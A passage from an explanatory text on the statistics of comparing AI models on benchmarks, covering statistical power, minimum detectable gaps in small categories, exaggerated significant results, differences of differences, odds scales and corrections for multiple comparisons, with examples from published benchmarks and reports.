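A gap is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed gap is roughly normally distributed around the true gap, so if the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, only about half of observed gaps will be significant, which means the power is 50%. For 80% power, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The minimum detectable gap is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.

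For two models that answer the same right-or-wrong items, the standard error of the gap is √((d − g²)/n), where d is the share of discordant items and g is the true gap. Setting g equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for g gives

minimum detectable gap = 2.80 × √(d/(n + 7.85)),

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80. The result depends on how often the two models disagree:

| Items | 10% discordant | 20% discordant | 30% discordant | 40% discordant |
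|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | none | none | 25 points | 29 points |
| 50 | none | 16 points | 20 points | 23 points |
| 100 | 9 points | 12 points | 15 points | 17 points |
| 300 | 5 points | 7 points | 9 points | 10 points |
| 500 | 4 points | 6 points | 7 points | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 4 points | 5 points | 6 points |

"None" means no gap is detectable with 80% power. The gap can't be larger than the discordant share, so two models that disagree on 10% of items differ by at most 10 points, and 50 items are too few to detect even that gap reliably. When 30% of items are discordant, no gap is detectable under the formula in a category with fewer than about 20 items.

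*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) uses a simpler formula, 2.80 × √(d/n), which leaves g² out of the variance. For 30 items with 30% discordant, it gives 28 points instead of 25, but the two formulas give nearly the same results above 100 items.

Both formulas use the normal approximation, which slightly overstates power for small categories. With 30 items, 30% of them discordant, and a true gap of 25 points, summing the binomial probabilities gives a power of about 77% for the mid-p version of McNemar's test and 67% for the exact version.

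On the invented test, 40% of the algebra items are discordant, so the minimum detectable gap in algebra is 29 points. If A's true lead in algebra is the observed 20 points, a category of this size would show a significant difference only about 45% of the time. On the whole test, where 21% of items are discordant, the minimum detectable gap is 5.7 points.

Another limit doesn't depend on power. With the mid-p test, a lead of four items or fewer is never significant, because even the most favourable split, 4 to 0, has a p-value of 0.06, and any additional discordant items weaken the result. For its lead to be significant, a model therefore has to be ahead by at least five items, which is 17 points in a category of 30 and 50 points in a category of ten.

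Lin points out that an observed gap smaller than the minimum detectable gap can still be significant, because the minimum detectable gap is the smallest true gap that a test would usually detect. An observed gap between 1.96 and 2.80 standard errors is significant, but if the true gap is the same size, a repeat of the test would often miss it.

### How many items a gap requires

Solving the same equation for n gives the number of items needed to detect a gap of a chosen size:

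n = 7.85 × (d − g²)/g².

When 30% of items are discordant, detecting a 20-point gap takes about 50 items, a 10-point gap about 230, a 5-point gap about 930 and a 2-point gap about 5,900. Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many items.

Miller gives a more general formula that also covers graded scores and repeated runs:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/g².

Here ω² (omega squared) is the variance across items of the difference between the two models' success probabilities. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² are the models' average within-item variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per item.

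Miller illustrates the formula with two models whose item scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. The scores are the probabilities the models assign to the correct answers, so there is no within-item variance. Each model's scores have a variance of 1/12, so the variance of the difference is

1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/12.

The paper gives 1/9 instead, which would be correct for a correlation of 1/3. With this value, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, but the correct number is about 730. As of February 2026, the preprint's submission history listed no corrected version, only the original from November 2024.

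Miller concludes from the example that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. Despite the error, that minimum isn't too high for benchmarks with right-or-wrong scores. If the same two models answer each question once and each answer is scored right or wrong, each model's within-item variance is 1/6. The total variance then rises from 1/12 to 5/12, and detecting a 3-point gap takes about 3,600 questions.

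Repeated runs can partly make up for having few questions. In another example with the same kind of models, Miller calculates that ten runs per question instead of one would lower the minimum detectable gap on 198 questions from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With the correct variance, the minimum gap falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points, the same reduction as having 3.6 times as many questions would give. The benefit is smaller if the models usually give the same result on every run, as they did on the LeetCode problems.

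### Planned and actual power on leaderboards

In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) tested whether this kind of planning works on real results. For three pairs of models with gaps of 6 to 10 points, Kotawala calculated the number of questions needed for 80% power, drew that many at random from the results, and ran McNemar's test. Across 1,000 repetitions per pair, the test detected the gap 80% to 83% of the time.

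Kotawala then compared five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. This gave 40 comparisons. For each one, Kotawala asked whether the benchmark had enough questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power:

| Observed gap | Comparisons | Too few questions |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
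| More than 5 points | 23 | 0 |

These were whole benchmarks, one with 10,042 items, so a gap of a few points in a category of 30 items is far too small to detect.

Having too few questions by this criterion means only that the observed gap is less than 2.80 standard errors. Kotawala acknowledges that the criterion adds nothing to the p-value for a single pair. For example, a gap of 0.46 points on the benchmark with 10,042 questions had a p-value of 0.049, but detecting a true gap of that size with 80% power would take about twice as many questions.

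An analyst who has only a calculator for unpaired comparisons can estimate how many items a paired comparison needs by multiplying the calculator's result by 1 minus the correlation between the two models' item scores. For example, if the models have accuracies of 65% and 60% and the correlation is 0.3, an unpaired comparison needs about 1,471 items per model. Multiplying this by 0.7 gives 1,030, very close to the 1,028 from the paired formula. Kotawala warns against making the same adjustment to a formula that includes only one model's variance. That formula gives 736 items before the adjustment and 515 after it, which is half the correct number.

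Across the 40 comparisons, an unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's formula is paired, because it includes the covariance between the models.

Related items multiply the required number of questions by the design effect. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with 12,032 questions, the fourth-ranked model in Kotawala's data led the fifth by 6.6 points. If the questions were independent, 432 would be enough to detect this gap. But the lead came mostly from certain subjects, and treating the 14 subjects as clusters gave a design effect of 31.5 and a requirement of 13,621 questions. The larger number is relevant to whether the lead would carry over to other subjects. Treating the 14 subjects as a random sample is too cautious for someone interested only in those subjects.

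### Category sizes in current benchmarks

MMLU-Pro has about 859 questions per subject, but specialized benchmarks often have fewer than 50 per category, and sometimes only two or three.

*MATH-Perturb* (2025) tests mathematical reasoning with 279 problems in seven subjects, including 79 in algebra and 21 in geometry. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) asks for proofs. Its undergraduate part has 200 problems in 11 subjects, with 33 each in probability and mathematical analysis but only three each in graph theory and operations research. Its other part, based on qualifying exams, has 45 problems in five subjects. LiveBench, a frequently updated benchmark, averaged 55 questions per task, according to Bowyer and colleagues. FrontierMath has roughly 300 problems, an average of about 13 per category.

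These are the minimum detectable gaps for right-or-wrong scoring with 30% discordant items:

| Benchmark | Items per category | Minimum detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 859 on average | 5 points |
| *MATH-Perturb*, algebra | 79 | 16 points |
| LiveBench | 55 on average | 19 points |
| *AdvancedMathBench*, probability | 33 | 24 points |
| *MATH-Perturb*, geometry | 21 | 29 points |
| *AdvancedMathBench*, largest qualifying-exam subject | 14 | none |
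| FrontierMath | 13 on average | none |
| *AdvancedMathBench*, undergraduate graph theory | 3 | none |

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) divides its questions even more finely. It has 236 questions about linguistics and literature, and its main comparison uses 222 of them. The questions fall into 27 overlapping subcategories with 2 to 47 questions each, and 11 of the subcategories have eight or fewer. Answers can earn partial credit, so the formula for right-or-wrong items doesn't apply directly, but having so few questions still limits what a subcategory score can show.

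Enlarging the categories of an expert-written benchmark can be expensive. Bowyer and colleagues mention CUAD, a set of 510 labelled legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to produce. It covers 25 types of contract, with about 20 contracts per type. If each contract were one right-or-wrong item and 30% of items were discordant, detecting a 10-point gap within every type would take about 5,700 contracts, which would cost more than $22 million at the same price per contract.

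### The best and worst categories are often the smallest

Small categories are more likely to have extreme scores because their standard errors are larger. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 70% in each of ten categories, five with 10 items and five with 100. Its highest category score will come from a small category almost 90% of the time, and its lowest about 85% of the time. A list of the model's strengths and weaknesses would then consist mostly of small categories, even though the model is equally accurate in all ten.

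This is the main lesson of Wainer's "most dangerous equation". One of his examples is kidney cancer in the US, where the highest and lowest rates both occur mostly in counties with few inhabitants.

The LALA results show a similar pattern. Foster and colleagues averaged the scores of 17 models in each subcategory. Human graders scored one set of answers, and the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol scored answers to reworded versions of the questions. The human graders' highest average was 69.6%, in probabilistic logic, and their next highest was 52.0%. Both subcategories have three questions. Sol's lowest average was 8.1%, in cognitive pragmatics, which has two questions. The human graders' average there was 35.3%.

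The human averages have a standard deviation of 11 points among the 11 subcategories with eight or fewer questions, compared with 7 points among the 16 larger ones. However, the lowest human average came from a subcategory with 20 questions, and some of the differences are probably real. But averaging over 17 models doesn't remove the effect of chance in which questions a subcategory contains, because all the models answered the same ones. Foster and colleagues say that skills with only a few questions need broader testing before anyone draws general conclusions.

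### Significant gaps from small categories are exaggerated

When power is low, significant gaps also tend to overstate the true gap. In algebra, the standard error of the gap is 11 points, so an observed gap has to be larger than about 21.6 points to be significant. If A's true lead were 5 points, every significant result in A's favour would show more than four times the true lead.

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin described this problem in 2014. They recommended calculating how much a significant result would exaggerate the true effect on average, and how often it would have the wrong sign. For a standard error of 11 points, the normal distribution gives these values:

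| True gap | Power | Average size of a significant gap | Exaggeration | Significant gaps with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 7% | 26 points | 5.3 times | 11% |
| 10 points | 15% | 27 points | 2.7 times | 1.4% |
| 20 points | 44% | 30 points | 1.5 times | almost none |
| 30 points | 78% | 34 points | 1.1 times | almost none |

The average significant gap is between 26 and 34 points in every row, so an analyst can learn little from the size of a significant gap about which row applies. That takes outside information, such as the gap on the rest of the test or on similar benchmarks. If two models differ by 6 points overall, a true gap of 5 or 10 points in algebra is more plausible than one of 30.

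The exaggeration comes from selecting results by significance. The average of all observed gaps, significant or not, equals the true gap. Publishing every category result therefore avoids the exaggeration, but readers who remember only the significant ones will still overestimate the gaps.

Lin gives a real example of this. Lin tested ways to choose which frames of a long video an AI model sees before answering a question about it. When the model could see only one frame, Lin's method beat a simple baseline by 10.0 points on the first 200 questions (p = 0.009). On all 900 questions, including those 200, the lead was 2.7 points and no longer statistically significant, which implies a lead of only about 0.6 points on the other 700.

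The drop may not be due only to chance, because Lin had developed the method on the first 200 questions. The baseline was also weak because it used the first frame of each video, which is often a title or a black screen. Using the middle frame instead scored 2.4 points higher than Lin's method, although that difference was not significant.

Lin also separated the effect of chance from these problems. With eight frames, the method led the baseline by 1.2 points on the 900 questions. Lin drew 20,000 random sets of 200 questions from these results and calculated the lead in each. The lead was between −4.0 and +6.5 points in 95% of the sets, and the method scored below the baseline in about a third of all sets. Only 2.8% of the sets gave a significant result. With 200 of these questions, a lead has to be about 6 points to be significant, which is five times the lead on the full set.

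According to Lin, studies of frame selection typically report gains of 1 to 5 points. In Lin's own comparisons on 200 questions, the minimum detectable gap was 8.3 to 10.4 points. A finding of no significant difference from a test of that size is weak evidence that two methods are equally good. Even with all 900 questions, Lin could rule out a true gain of 5 points for the method but not one of 3 points.

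### What small expert-written sets can show

Small test sets can be well worth having despite these limits, because some important findings don't require much precision. A few dozen problems written by leading experts may represent difficult work better than thousands of simple questions do, and a benchmark developer might consider such tests among the most interesting.

Very large gaps are easy to detect. If one model has a true accuracy of 90% and another 10%, and their results are otherwise unrelated, the mid-p test has a power of about 97% with only ten items. Gaps this large occur when a new model can do something that earlier ones could hardly do at all.

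FrontierMath's hardest part, Tier 4, has 50 problems that professors and postdoctoral researchers designed as short research projects. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that solved 23 of 48 problems, not counting two public samples. The Wilson interval is 34% to 62%, so the score is only a rough estimate of the system's accuracy on problems of this kind. A lead of three problems is never significant, whichever problems each system solved, so a rival that solved 26 could not be significantly better. The 23 solutions do show that the system can solve such problems, which would be an important finding even with far fewer solutions.

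Reading the answers to a small set of questions can also reveal a kind of failure. One LALA question presents Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style of an AI chatbot and asks for an analysis. Human graders gave all 17 models zero. When the models answered ten reworded versions, Sol gave zero to 168 of the 170 answers. The models failed to explain how the new style changed the meaning and turned the speech into a parody. A single question can't show how common this weakness is in literary analysis, but researchers can write new questions to investigate it.

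Reading the items can also explain a gap that is already significant. When Lin added automatic transcripts of the soundtrack to 200 questions about surveillance videos, accuracy fell from 85% to 72%. Of the 28 answers whose correctness changed, 27 went from right to wrong. The videos were silent, but the transcription software had wrongly generated the words "thank you for watching" repeatedly in 160 of the 200 transcripts.

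## When a category gap shows a particular strength

The announcement that model A is especially good at algebra could mean that A scores higher in algebra than in other categories, that it scores higher in algebra than model B, or that its lead over B is larger in algebra than elsewhere. Each of these claims needs its own calculation. On the invented test, all three are true of the observed scores:

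| Claim | Calculation | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scores higher in algebra than in the other categories | 80 − 72.6 | 7.4 points | −7.4 to 22.3 |
| A beats B in algebra | 80 − 60 | 20 points | −1.5 to 41.5 |
| A's lead over B is larger in algebra than in the other categories | 20 − 5.1 | 14.9 points | −6.9 to 36.7 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Even on a much larger test, only the last one would show a relative strength, which is a category gap minus the same two models' gap on the other items. A model that is better at everything would also beat B in algebra, and almost any model scores higher on a category with easy items.

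### High and low scores of a single model

OpenAI published two figures in November 2026 that look like a strength and a weakness. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimated how often the company's coding agents succeeded without human intervention on tasks that its researchers gave them. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) described the agents as "great at watching tests, shaky at writing core code".

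EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the figures cover August 1 to October 18 but gives no task counts or intervals for them. Chance is still unlikely to explain a 54-point gap. The chart of success rates in an earlier OpenAI post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), left out any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. With only 50 independent tasks of each kind, the Wilson intervals would be 66% to 88% for monitoring and 15% to 38% for serving code.

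A bigger problem is that the two groups contain different tasks. Monitoring may be easier, for people as well as for agents. Monitoring tasks may also be shorter, and agents complete shorter tasks more often. In October, they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that better choices could explain part of the improvement since March. These choices could also affect the comparison between the two kinds of work, for example if researchers delegate all their monitoring but only the most tedious or most difficult serving code.

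How OpenAI measures success may also matter. For the September post, an AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded uncertain outcomes. If the outcome of a monitoring task is harder to judge than whether code works, this exclusion would affect the two groups differently. The 25% figure for serving tasks also counts only successes without human intervention, so the 75% that Udinmwen describes as failures can include tasks that an agent finished after a person corrected it. In the September data, people had intervened in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

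A manager deciding what to delegate can use the two percentages as they are, because the reason for a low success rate hardly matters to that decision. Showing that agents are particularly good at monitoring requires a comparison, such as with another model's or human engineers' success rates on the same two groups of tasks. If the engineers also completed 79% of the monitoring tasks and 25% of the serving tasks in the expected time, the agents would have no particular strength or weakness compared with people.

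Mosolova and Seddah (2026) report such a comparison in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*. They tested 30 models on quiz questions about 288 topics, with 30 questions per topic, and found the models strong in history, geography and mathematics but much weaker on celebrities, music, films and news. For example, all 30 models correctly gave the diameter of a golden sphere in the town of Auroville, but only four correctly said what is on a pin in *The Hunger Games*. These results alone could mean that the questions about popular culture were harder. Each topic has three difficulty levels, but expert questions about music and history may not be equally hard.

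A pilot study with human players provides better evidence. People's scores declined gradually from the easy questions to the hard ones. On the topics where models did badly, the models' scores were about equally low at all three difficulty levels, so they also failed questions that people found easy. Harder questions alone would not explain this pattern, which suggests that the models lack knowledge that human quiz players have, although a pilot study can't measure the difference precisely.

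### The difference of differences

To calculate a relative strength, the analyst subtracts one gap from another:

(A's accuracy in algebra − B's accuracy in algebra) − (A's accuracy elsewhere − B's accuracy elsewhere).

Statisticians call this a difference of differences, or an interaction. The same four numbers can be arranged in another order:

(A's accuracy in algebra − A's accuracy elsewhere) − (B's accuracy in algebra − B's accuracy elsewhere).

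This form uses B's scores to gauge how hard the items are. If the algebra items were easier and both models scored 10 points higher on them, the difference of differences would stay the same. On the invented test, A scores 7.4 points higher in algebra than elsewhere and B scores 7.4 points lower, so the difference of differences is 14.9 points when calculated from unrounded figures.

Algebra and the other categories contain different items, so the two gaps are independent and their variances add up. The paired standard error of A's lead is 11.0 points in algebra and 2.05 points on the other 470 items. The standard error of the difference is therefore

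√(11.0² + 2.05²) = 11.1 points,

and the 95% interval is 14.9 ± 21.8, or about −7 to 37 points. The p-value is 0.18. A's relative strength in algebra could be very large, but the data are also compatible with a lead that is the same everywhere, or even somewhat smaller in algebra.

A's lead in algebra has to be compared with its lead on the other items rather than on the whole test, because the whole test includes algebra. Subtracting A's overall lead of 6 points would give 14 points instead of 14.9. The error is small here but grows with the category's share of the items, and for a category with half the items it would halve the relative strength.

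Comparing only two models also can't show whether algebra is a strength of A or a weakness of B. If eight other models had all scored about 7 points higher in algebra than in other categories, the algebra items would probably be easy, A would be typical, and B would be unusually weak at algebra. If they had all scored about 7 points lower in algebra, A would be unusually strong at it.

### Why relative strengths are hard to detect

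Suppose an analyst divides a test into two equal halves and asks whether A's lead is larger in one half than in the other. Each half has half the items, so the standard error of its gap is √2 times that of the overall gap. The two gaps are independent, so subtracting one from the other multiplies the standard error by √2 again, making it twice that of the overall gap.

On the invented test, A's overall lead of 6 points has a standard error of 2.04 points and is clearly significant. If A led by 9 points on one half of the items and 3 on the other, the contrast between the halves would also be 6 points, but with a standard error of about 4.1 points it would not be significant. Detecting a contrast takes four times as many items as detecting an overall gap of the same size. If the contrast is half as large as the overall gap, it takes sixteen times as many.

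Unequal parts make the problem worse. If a category contains a share f of the items, and the models disagree equally often in every category, the standard error of the contrast is

1/√(f(1 − f))

times that of the overall gap. Algebra contains 6% of the items, so the factor is 4.2 and the expected standard error is 8.6 points. The actual value of 11.1 points is higher because the models disagree on 40% of the algebra items, compared with 20% of the others.

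Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 30 algebra items. Adding thousands of items in other categories would reduce the standard error only from 11.1 to 11.0 points. Detecting a true relative strength of 15 points with 80% power would require about 150 algebra items.

### "Significant in X but not in Y"

Analysts often skip the difference of differences and compare the results of two significance tests instead. The argument usually goes like this:

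1. A's lead over B in category X is statistically significant.
2. A's lead over B in category Y is not statistically significant.
3. So A is better than B in X, and the two are about equal in Y.
4. So A has a particular strength in X.

The first two statements can be true without supporting the third. As with A's lead in algebra, a result that is not significant doesn't show that two models are equal. The first two statements also don't support the weaker claim that A's true lead is smaller in Y than in X. Whether a gap is significant depends on its standard error as well as its size, so a larger gap can fail a significance test that a smaller one passes.

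On the invented test, A's lead of 5.1 points in the other nine categories is significant (p = 0.01), but its 20-point lead in algebra is not. The argument would therefore imply that A is particularly strong outside algebra, although its observed lead there is only about a quarter as large as in algebra.

The argument also fails when both categories have the same standard error. *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant* (Gelman and Stern, 2006) gives the example of two estimates, 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first is 2.5 standard errors from zero and clearly significant, while the second is only one standard error away and is not significant. But the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so the difference is far from significant. The paper also describes research on male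 homosexuality in which the number of older brothers had a significant effect and the number of older sisters did not, although the two effects were not significantly different.

The problem also arises when p-values are far from the 0.05 threshold. *Marginally Significant Effects as Evidence for Hypotheses* (Gelman, 2016) compares p-values of 0.005 and 0.2. Most researchers would treat 0.005 as strong evidence and 0.2 as none. The two results are 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero, so they differ by 1.5. The standard error of that difference is 1.4, so two identical experiments could easily produce both results.

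An analyst who infers that A's lead differs between two categories because it is significant in only one will often be wrong. Suppose A has the same true lead in both categories, and each has enough items to detect it with 50% power. Half the time, one result will be significant and the other will not. With 80% power, this still happens 32% of the time. The mistake is common among experienced researchers too. Gelman (2005) reported seeing it twice in a couple of weeks, in a talk by a leading political scientist and a paper by a psychologist.

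### Percentage points and odds

A difference of differences depends on the scale. Percentage points are the usual choice, but they leave little room for a lead when accuracy is near 100%. If B gets 94% of the items in a category right, A can lead by at most 6 points there.

One alternative is to compare odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. An accuracy of 80% corresponds to odds of 4, and 50% corresponds to odds of 1. Analysts usually take the logarithm of the odds, so that the difference between two log-odds measures how many times larger one model's odds are. The two scales can give opposite answers about where a lead is larger:

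| | Easy category | Hard category |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of A | 98% | 60% |
| Accuracy of B | 94% | 50% |
| Gap in percentage points | 4 | 10 |
| Odds of A | 49 | 1.5 |
| Odds of B | 15.7 | 1 |
| Ratio of the odds | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Gap in log-odds | 1.14 | 0.41 |

A's lead is larger in the hard category when measured in percentage points, but larger in the easy category when measured in log-odds. A makes a third as many mistakes as B in the easy category and four fifths as many in the hard one.

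Both calculations are correct, and they suit different purposes. Someone with a thousand tasks like those in each category will get 100 more hard tasks done by choosing A, but only 40 more easy ones. If a mistake is expensive, the same person may care more that A makes 20 mistakes on the easy tasks instead of 60.

Log-odds are often better for judging an underlying skill. Many statistical models of tests assume that the log-odds of a right answer equal the test taker's ability minus the item's difficulty. Suppose A's ability is one unit higher than B's in every category. In a category where B gets 50% right, A gets 73%, and in one where B gets 95%, A gets 98%. A leads by 23 points in the first and 3 in the second, even though it has no relative strength in either. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses a log-odds scale of this kind to rank models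 by category.

One weakness of this scale is that a perfect score has infinite log-odds, so analysts usually add half an item to both the number of right answers and the number of wrong answers. Another is that converting scores to log-odds doesn't undo the effect of guessing on multiple-choice tests. On the quiz questions that Mosolova and Seddah used, a model that guesses gets about 25% right, so two models with very different knowledge can both score close to 25% on a difficult topic.

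On the invented test, A's odds of answering correctly are 2.7 times B's in algebra and 1.3 times B's elsewhere, so A's advantage is about 2.1 times as large in algebra. The 95% interval for this factor is 0.7 to 6.4, which includes 1, so the result is not significant on the odds scale either.

When the scales give different results, a claim of a particular strength should specify the scale. If A has the higher true accuracy in one category and B in another, the choice of scale doesn't affect the comparison, because higher accuracy always means higher odds. Such a reversal is therefore stronger evidence of different skills than a lead that is larger in one category than in another.

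### One lucky category in ten

With ten categories, one can easily look special by chance even if the models are equally good at everything. A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false finding, but ten independent tests have a 40% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95^10).

The size of the gaps is misleading too. Suppose two equally good models take a test with ten categories of 30 items each, and they disagree on 40% of the items. The gap in each category then has a standard error of 11.5 points. The largest of the ten gaps will typically be about 20 points, and has roughly a 70% chance of being at least that large. If model A is truly 6 points better in every category, its largest lead will typically be about 23 points. A's 20-point lead in algebra is therefore ordinary if algebra is the category where its lead is largest.

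The quiz benchmark has 288 topics of 30 questions each, so chance produces far more extreme results. A model with a true accuracy of 60% on every topic would typically score about 83% on its best topic and 33% on its worst. Comparing two equally good models on every topic would produce about 14 significant gaps. Comparing every pair among 30 models on every topic would take more than 125,000 tests, about 6,000 of which could be significant by chance. Mosolova and Seddah also group the topics into 24 broader categories, which gives more questions per category and far fewer comparisons.

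### Correcting for many comparisons

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For ten tests, a p-value must be at most 0.005 instead of 0.05. Each test then has at most a 0.5% chance of a false finding, so the chance of any false finding across all ten can't exceed 5%, even if the tests are related.

Sture Holm published an improvement on Bonferroni's correction in 1979. The analyst sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8 and so on, stopping at the first one above its threshold. The thresholds can become less strict because the correction only has to limit the chance of any false finding. If the smallest p-value belongs to a real difference, at most nine tests remain that could produce a false finding. If not, the error has already happened and further errors don't count. Holm's method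 gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and finds at least as many differences, so there is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni's for p-values.

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed in 1995 the less strict goal of limiting the false discovery rate, the average share of false findings among all findings. In their method, the analyst compares the smallest of ten p-values with 0.005, the next with 0.010, and so on in steps of 0.005. The largest p-value at or below its limit counts as a finding, and so do all smaller ones. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5% if the tests are independent or have some forms of dependence.

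With ten invented p-values, the methods give different answers:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0053 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 to 10 | 0.18 or more | 0.005 | 0.010 to 0.050 | 0.030 to 0.050 |

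Without a correction, five results are significant. Bonferroni's method leaves one, Holm's two, and Benjamini and Hochberg's four.

The right correction depends on how the results will be used. A developer looking for weaknesses to investigate can accept a few false leads. Benjamini and Hochberg's method suits this use because it misses fewer real weaknesses than Holm's. A company that wants to advertise a particular strength should use Holm's method, because even one false claim is a problem. Partial pooling, which pulls each noisy category result toward the overall result, is an alternative to both corrections.

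Correcting for multiple comparisons makes small categories even less informative. With 12 discordant items in algebra, A would have to win at least 11 of them, a lead of 33 points, to pass the Bonferroni threshold. With 288 topics, the threshold is 0.00017, and the gap between two models would have to be about 43 points to pass it.

### Intervals that hold together

Ordinary 95% intervals have the same problem as uncorrected tests. Ten independent intervals have a 40% chance of including at least one that misses its true value. Simultaneous intervals are wider, so that all of them contain their true values 95% of the time. The simplest way to calculate them is with the Bonferroni correction, which here extends each interval 2.81 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. The interval for A's relative strength in algebra then runs from −16 to 46 points, compared with −7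 to 37.

For two models and ten separate categories, more complicated methods can hardly improve on this, because the category gaps are nearly independent. They can help when many models answer the same items. If model A gets a lucky score, it will look too good against every other model, so those comparisons tend to be wrong together and there are fewer separate chances of error. Arawjo criticizes using Bonferroni's method for such strongly related comparisons. The evalstats package automatically widens the intervals for all pairs of models and groups models that are statistically tied.

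Maia Polo and colleagues also use simultaneous intervals for their leaderboards. They estimate how human graders would rate each model on individual prompts and on categories of related prompts. They always choose simultaneous intervals, which are wider, because separate intervals would carry a high risk of putting at least one pair of models in the wrong order across a whole ranking.

The analyst can also test first whether A's lead varies between categories at all. To do this, the analyst subtracts the precision-weighted average gap from each category's gap, divides by that gap's standard error, squares the results and adds them up. If the true lead is the same everywhere, the sum for ten categories will average about 9 and will exceed 16.9 only 5% of the time. Because this is a single test, it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. It can detect many moderate differences that are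 too small to be significant individually, but it doesn't show which category is responsible.

### Naming the category in advance

The number of comparisons also depends on when the analyst chose the category. Someone who needs a model for algebra homework can decide before seeing any results to test only algebra. That is one comparison, so the ordinary interval of −7 to 37 points for A's relative strength is valid. If the same person looks at all ten categories and picks algebra because A did best there, that is ten comparisons, even if the final report mentions only one. The observed gap is then probably also too large, because luck helped algebra come first.

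Naming all ten categories in advance doesn't remove the need to correct for multiple comparisons, because each of the ten tests could still produce a false finding. The comparisons become difficult to count when the analyst also sets the category boundaries after seeing the results. For example, items on linear equations and inequalities could form one category or two, and an analyst who tries both and keeps the more striking result has made additional comparisons. Switching between percentage points and log-odds also adds comparisons.

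The classic warning comes from ISIS-2, a medical trial published in 1988 with about 17,000 patients who had suspected heart attacks. Half of them received aspirin, and 9.4% of these patients died of vascular causes within five weeks, compared with 11.8% of those who received a placebo. The researchers then divided the patients by astrological sign to show how misleading subgroup results can be:

| Birth sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo | Change in the odds of death |
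|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini or Libra | 11.1% | 10.2% | 9% higher (standard error 13) |
| All other signs | 9.0% | 12.1% | 28% lower (standard error 5) |

Aspirin's benefit was highly significant for patients born under ten astrological signs and absent for those born under the other two, Gemini and Libra. Doctors who reasoned from "significant in X, not in Y" would withhold an effective drug from patients born under those two signs.

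In this case, testing the difference would not have prevented the mistake. The two effects differ by 37 percentage points, with a standard error of √(13² + 5²), or 14. This gives a p-value of about 0.008, which is significant by the usual standard. But nobody had a reason to single out Gemini and Libra in advance, and there are 66 ways to choose two signs out of twelve. The Bonferroni correction therefore multiplies the p-value by 66, which gives about 0.5.

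Most people recognize the astrological result as chance because they can't imagine how a birth sign would change the effect of aspirin. Chance results are harder to recognize in benchmark categories because a plausible explanation is nearly always available. If A did best in algebra, its developer may have trained it on more mathematics, and if it did best in history, its training data may have included more books. An explanation the analyst thought of only after seeing the result adds little to the evidence.

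New items are the best test of a strength that an analyst noticed only after seeing the results. The analyst names algebra as the category, writes or collects new algebra items, and calculates the relative strength using only those items for the algebra score. There is only one comparison, so no correction for multiple comparisons is necessary. The analyst should plan for a smaller difference than the one first observed. If A's true relative strength in algebra is 8 points instead of 15, detecting it with 80% power would take more than 900 new algebra items, even with the results from the other 470 items already available.

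## Whether category scores measure separate skills

If model A kept its 20-point lead over model B on thousands of new algebra items, the estimate of that lead would be precise. But the lead would show a separate algebra skill only if the algebra items measured something the rest of the test does not. Even if A's lead were larger in algebra than elsewhere, general ability could explain it, because algebra items might separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than other items do.

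An analyst needs results from many test takers, not just two models, to see whether the ones who do well in algebra are simply the ones who do well overall. Educational researchers, who call a category score a subscore, have studied this problem for decades because students and schools want more detail than a total score.

### Reliability

A standard error of 8 points is small when the models on a leaderboard range from 20% to 90%, and large when their true accuracies all lie between 70% and 75%. Reliability compares the error with the differences between models. It is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences, so it runs from 0 (pure chance) to 1 (no error). It also equals the correlation between scores on two parallel versions of the same test.

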